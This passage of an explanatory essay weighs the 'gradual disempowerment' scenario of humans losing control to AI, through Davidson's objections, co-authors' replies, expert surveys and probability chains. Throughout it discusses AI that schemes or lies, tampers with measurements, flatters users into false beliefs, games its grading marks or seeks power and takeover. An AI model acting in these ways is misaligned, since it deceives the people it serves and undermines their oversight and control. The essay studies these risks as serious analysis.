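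Some of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit uses it for an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could gradually lose control even if all AI met this standard. He would accept Davidson's point if "aligned" meant the much higher standard of carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson replied that even under the lower standard, he would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

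Another of the paper's authors thinks the scenario is hardly less likely for depending on misalignment, because today's AI systems are already imperfectly aligned. The same author expects that making AI safe will greatly reduce its performance. If researchers discovered how to make an AI fully trustworthy, but the trustworthy version did only 80% as much work, companies that used it would lose customers to companies that didn't. Misaligned AI would then spread even though everyone knew how to avoid it.

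In that case, competition and misalignment are parts of the same problem, and it makes little sense to ask which is to blame. Davidson partly agrees. He accepts that competition could push people to hand over power to AI that isn't aligned well enough, and he prefers that description of the danger to one in which the economy, the state and culture make one another worse.

### Three conditions for staying in charge

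Another critic, writing in an online discussion of the paper, listed three conditions under which people would probably stay in charge:

- AI doesn't tell serious lies or tamper with measurements if its makers try to prevent this.
- No powerful society gives AI strong rights, especially property rights, before people are fairly confident that it shares human values.
- No war that could destroy humanity ever looks worth fighting.

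If these hold, owners know what their AI is doing and can give it different work. Politicians can change a system whose results are obviously terrible, and people can still choose what to watch and read. The critic could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power in such a world, or why voters would not elect a politician who promised to stop the machines from starving everyone.

The critic is not sure that the first condition will hold. The critic roughly guesses that there is a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing people will scheme against them and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that it will still lie in serious ways. Together these give a 28% chance of failure (20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%). But such a failure would be a case of misaligned AI, so it fits Davidson's objection.

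One of the paper's authors accepted most of this list of conditions but thought people could lose a lot of control without any of them fully failing. A company can manipulate its customers using only true statements. The law can deny AI every right while managers let it make all the decisions. An executive who notices that their company is doing harm can stop it, but may be unable to stop competitors from doing the same. The author expected the condition about rights to weaken first.

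The critic replied that most shareholders today have little idea what their companies do, yet still get the profits. This is a strong reply, and it applies to the whole scenario. The critic asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

### Whether leaders would see it coming

Davidson thinks an account of everyone losing control this way has to explain how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose it. If AI is aligned, these people can have truthful advisers far more intelligent than any human. The advisers would warn them, and they would have every reason to listen. These leaders number only a few dozen, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate.

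Davidson could not think of a realistic choice that would make such people lose their power permanently. He suggests that, in the worst case, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems fought over the economy, then come out and take charge of whatever their own systems had won.

A co-author of the paper answered that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Davidson thought this was a fair point. He added that AI advisers seem more likely to give enough warning if everybody would die than if the future would merely be much worse than it could have been. If so, leaders are less likely to get a clear warning about relative disempowerment, the outcome that *WALL-E* depicts.

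Kulveit doubts that a government's AI would work for its leaders, because it might serve the government as an institution instead. Davidson asks why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. It might, but an AI could keep a country safe and prosperous for a century without leaving its ministers anything to decide.

Leaders might also see the loss coming and accept it. One co-author imagines a leader who settles for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI can do anything. A person who cares 3% less about each year than the one before it gives the world a century from now about 5% of the weight of today's. Once some leaders accept such a deal, even leaders who care about the distant future may have to do the same to have any influence later.

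Davidson thinks this story involves misalignment without saying so, since a leader with aligned AI could leave power to a system that shared the leader's goals. The co-author disagrees, saying that circumstances alone can force people to choose between power now and control later. Davidson also expects leaders to become more cautious once they can look forward to very long, very good lives. Neither has evidence about how people would behave in such a position.

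Leaders who all want restraint might still disagree on its terms. Suppose a treaty to slow automation would save two countries a combined $100 billion. The country ahead in AI wants $70 billion of this as compensation for giving up its lead, and the other won't accept less than $50 billion. They reach no deal, although almost any division would leave both better off than no treaty.

A single company can face a similar difficulty. In its profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI and then sees the share price collapse, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors understand what is happening and have the formal power to stop it, but doing so would ruin the company.

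The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Many AI industry leaders have publicly warned of a danger, as Davidson would predict. But the employees who signed the July letter also said that no company could realistically slow down alone. Governments have hardly begun to negotiate, so it is too early to say that coordination has failed.

### Whether AI can stay half aligned

The gradual scenario is most distinctive when AI serves people imperfectly but does not try to take power from them. Davidson doubts that this state would last, much as Carl Shulman did in the exchange with Paul Christiano. While people were slowly losing control, companies could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, they would build better successors, which would make further progress. Badly aligned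 systems would make little progress, and people would face the more familiar danger of AI that hides its goals.

In an intermediate case, the AI doesn't care about solving alignment and only does whatever earns it a good mark. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, because such an AI would have no reason to hide what it had done once it had the mark. They would then keep trying to fix it, and might either succeed or accidentally create an AI that does seek power.

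He adds that the halfway state could last after all, because alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and takes on more complicated work. Suppose an AI has 90 serious flaws, and each new generation fixes a third of those it inherits. After ten generations, fewer than two are left. But if each generation's harder work also introduces ten new flaws, the number never falls below 30, because an AI with 30 flaws fixes ten and gains ten. Whether AI stays half aligned therefore depends on how quickly it fixes flaws compared with how quickly new ones appear, and nobody knows how to estimate that for systems that don't exist yet.

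### The case for waiting

Davidson's most practical argument is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. A gradual loss of control would happen visibly over years, and people would understand it much better than they do now and have more capable AI to help them. If everyone were losing out, they would all want a solution. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes visible, however, it may be too late, and powerful opponents will be resisting every countermeasure. Davidson concludes that most work on gradual loss of control can wait.

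This assumes that people will still be able to act once the problem is obvious. In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud said that societies need to improve their institutions before people lose their real power. He expects the early years to be pleasant, with better services and cheaper goods, and possibly a long period when little seems wrong. The frightening part would come later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that people must compete with it for land or energy.

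Growth of this kind gives little warning. If machines use 0.1% of a country's land and their use doubles every three years, they will use about 13% after 21 years. People might still regard that as a planning problem, but six years later machines will use 51%.

Resisting the loss of control could also bring it about. Duvenaud suggested that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and unlimited time to protest, governments might decide they could no longer tolerate as much civil disobedience as they do today. Wiblin pointed out that, on this argument, people would lose their political power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed, and added that governments will no longer need to let people move around freely to get them to work.

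*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who expects people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years. The expert suspects that those years may be the only time when action can help avoid the worst outcomes.

Waiting makes sense for work that depends on the details of future AI, such as rules for how one country's systems should check another's promises. It makes much less sense for measures that take a long time or require bargaining power, such as building a large public fund. Duvenaud agrees with Davidson that research on preventing a sudden takeover still gets far too little investment.

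### Davidson's own best version

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario he could. It begins with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for particular customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it has preferences of its own and spends some of its effort on them. It is so useful that anyone who refuses to work with it falls behind.

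People then adjust their beliefs to suit what they are already doing. They decide that it's only fair for AI to pursue its own projects, or that what happens 20 years from now is not their concern. Most prefer AI that plays down the danger. A few companies still sell truthful AI, but only to a minority, and other people take the warnings as personal attacks. Some cautious people invest to keep a stake in the future. But they have to use the same flawed AI, and they start fewer AI companies because they disapprove of the industry, so their share shrinks. In the end, the AI gives its users a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own purposes.

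In this version, hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to agree to stop the process, and few of them have a strong selfish reason to, because it won't kill them. They also can't trust one another's AIs. One country's AI could verify a promise from another's only by inspecting that AI's code and all its training data. The second country won't allow that, because it can't verify the first country's AI either.

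Davidson considers this story coherent but unlikely. He says that culture often changes radically because older people die, and that in this future they may not. He also expects fewer people to hold power, which would make an agreement easier. A participant in the discussion replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they retire and lose touch, and that the paper expects the same to happen to nearly everyone.

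The AI in this story is misaligned, so the story is consistent with Davidson's main objection. He therefore wrote a second version in which researchers have solved alignment. In this version, companies could build truthful AI, but they don't, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers make the companies look bad. The companies refuse to admit this even to themselves, so their executives have no honest adviser either. A few people who want the truth hold on to less than 1% of the world's wealth, and lose the vote on how humanity should use the rest.

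He found this more convincing than he had expected. The pressure towards flattery is real, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. But the second version is fragile. Companies need AI to be truthful on tasks where they can check the answer, and Davidson thinks this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want honest AI for themselves. One truthful system, kept by a single laboratory for internal use, could be enough to warn the people in charge.

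### What the published estimates measure

A few people have estimated the probability of this scenario or something close to it, but their estimates cover different outcomes. In 2024 Andrew Critch, who helped write the production web story, put the chance of what he calls "industrial dehumanization" at about 50%. He means human extinction that occurs as automated industries gradually stop supplying what people need to live, so his estimate excludes any future in which people lose control but survive in comfort.

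Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, which defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. That estimate covers every cause, so it does not measure how likely gradual disempowerment is to run its full course. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely get partway through that process and then either fail at alignment or lose to a much faster takeover.

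A participant in the discussion of the three conditions put the chance of either gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy at around 40%. This estimate combines the two outcomes Davidson is most careful to separate, so he could accept it and still think that only a small part of the 40% involves everyone losing control.

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked dozens of researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say which kind was most likely. One of the options resembled the slow failure in the first half of Christiano's essay. No option came out clearly ahead, and the respondents had little confidence in their answers. They took the slow route about as seriously as several faster ones. The survey predates ChatGPT, and because respondents were told to assume a catastrophe,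 it doesn't measure how likely they thought any of these routes was.

In the largest recent study, Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy". The study's definition of this risk is close to the subject here and covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives or become "cognitively enfeebled".

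On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks in the study, including this one, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective steps to prevent it. Power centralisation scored higher, at 18% if organisations carry on as they are and 11% with those steps. This fits Davidson's view that a few people gaining power is the more likely danger, although different groups of experts rated the two risks.

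In this study, a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. In its published instructions, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level of severity if several kinds of harm were possible. If companies lost more than $100 billion by trusting bad advice from AI, that would count as a catastrophe, even if they then went back to human advisers.

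The experts gave quite different reasons in their written comments. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with pragmatic steps, and mentioned gradual disempowerment and lock-in. Another wrote that people who rely on chatbots for emotional support might kill themselves, which is a serious harm but not a loss of human control.

The five-year limit is a bigger problem for the gradual scenario, because most versions of it take decades. A low figure for 2030 is compatible with a high one for 2100. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their scale may suit sudden harms better than slow social change. On the other hand, they note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven forecasting record do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272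 experts*, Burnham quotes Saeri's co-author Peter Slattery, who describes the results as "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now".

None of these figures can settle whether Davidson or the paper is right. 80,000 Hours recommends in its profile that more people work on the danger, but says only that it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are.

### How the number of links affects the odds

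Another approach is to break the scenario into links and estimate each one. Suppose there are five:

1. People delegate most important decisions to AI.
2. Their supervision of it becomes a formality.
3. They lose their leverage over companies and governments.
4. The losses reinforce one another faster than people can correct them.
5. People can no longer reverse the process.

If the five links are independent and each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. On these assumptions, someone who finds every link fairly likely should still think the whole scenario is unlikely. The result rises to about 59% if each link has a 90% chance of holding, and falls to about 3% if each has a 50% chance.

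But the links are probably not independent, because the same conditions would make several of them more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI advances quickly under fierce competition, and that each link has a 90% chance if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Each link still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of the whole chain is now about 31%, halfway between 59% and 3%.

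Alternative routes also raise the figure. Supervision could become a formality because people lose the skill to check the AI, or because the AI works too fast for even skilled people to check. If each has an independent 70% chance, there is a 91% chance that at least one happens, and the figure for the chain of independent links rises from 17% to 22%. Adding the shared cause as well raises it to about 35%.

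| Assumptions | Chance that all five links hold |
|---|---|
| Independent links at 70% each | 17% |
| The same, with two routes to the second link | 22% |
| Links that share a cause and average 70% | 31% |
| Shared cause and two routes | 35% |

The result depends partly on how someone divides the story into links. Splitting one link into two and giving each 70% makes the scenario look less likely, although nothing about the world has changed. The list also leaves out some requirements, such as that no faster catastrophe happens first. Duvenaud thinks one most likely will.

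The critics doubt different links in the chain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the first will happen quickly, and they expect companies to pay for real supervision, which would prevent the second. Petr Jedlička doubts the fourth because he expects people to fight back. Davidson accepts much of the early part, including the end of wages and the state's weaker interest in its citizens. He is most sceptical about the fifth link and about a sixth, not on the list, in which the people at the top also lose control.

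The paper's argument is also least certain at this sixth link. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of the machines' wealth forever. This uncertainty has a large effect on the total. If the first five links together have a 31% chance and the sixth has a 25% chance, the chance that everyone loses control is about 8%. If the sixth has only a 10% chance, the total falls to 3%, and there is a 28% chance that nearly everyone loses control while a few people keep it.
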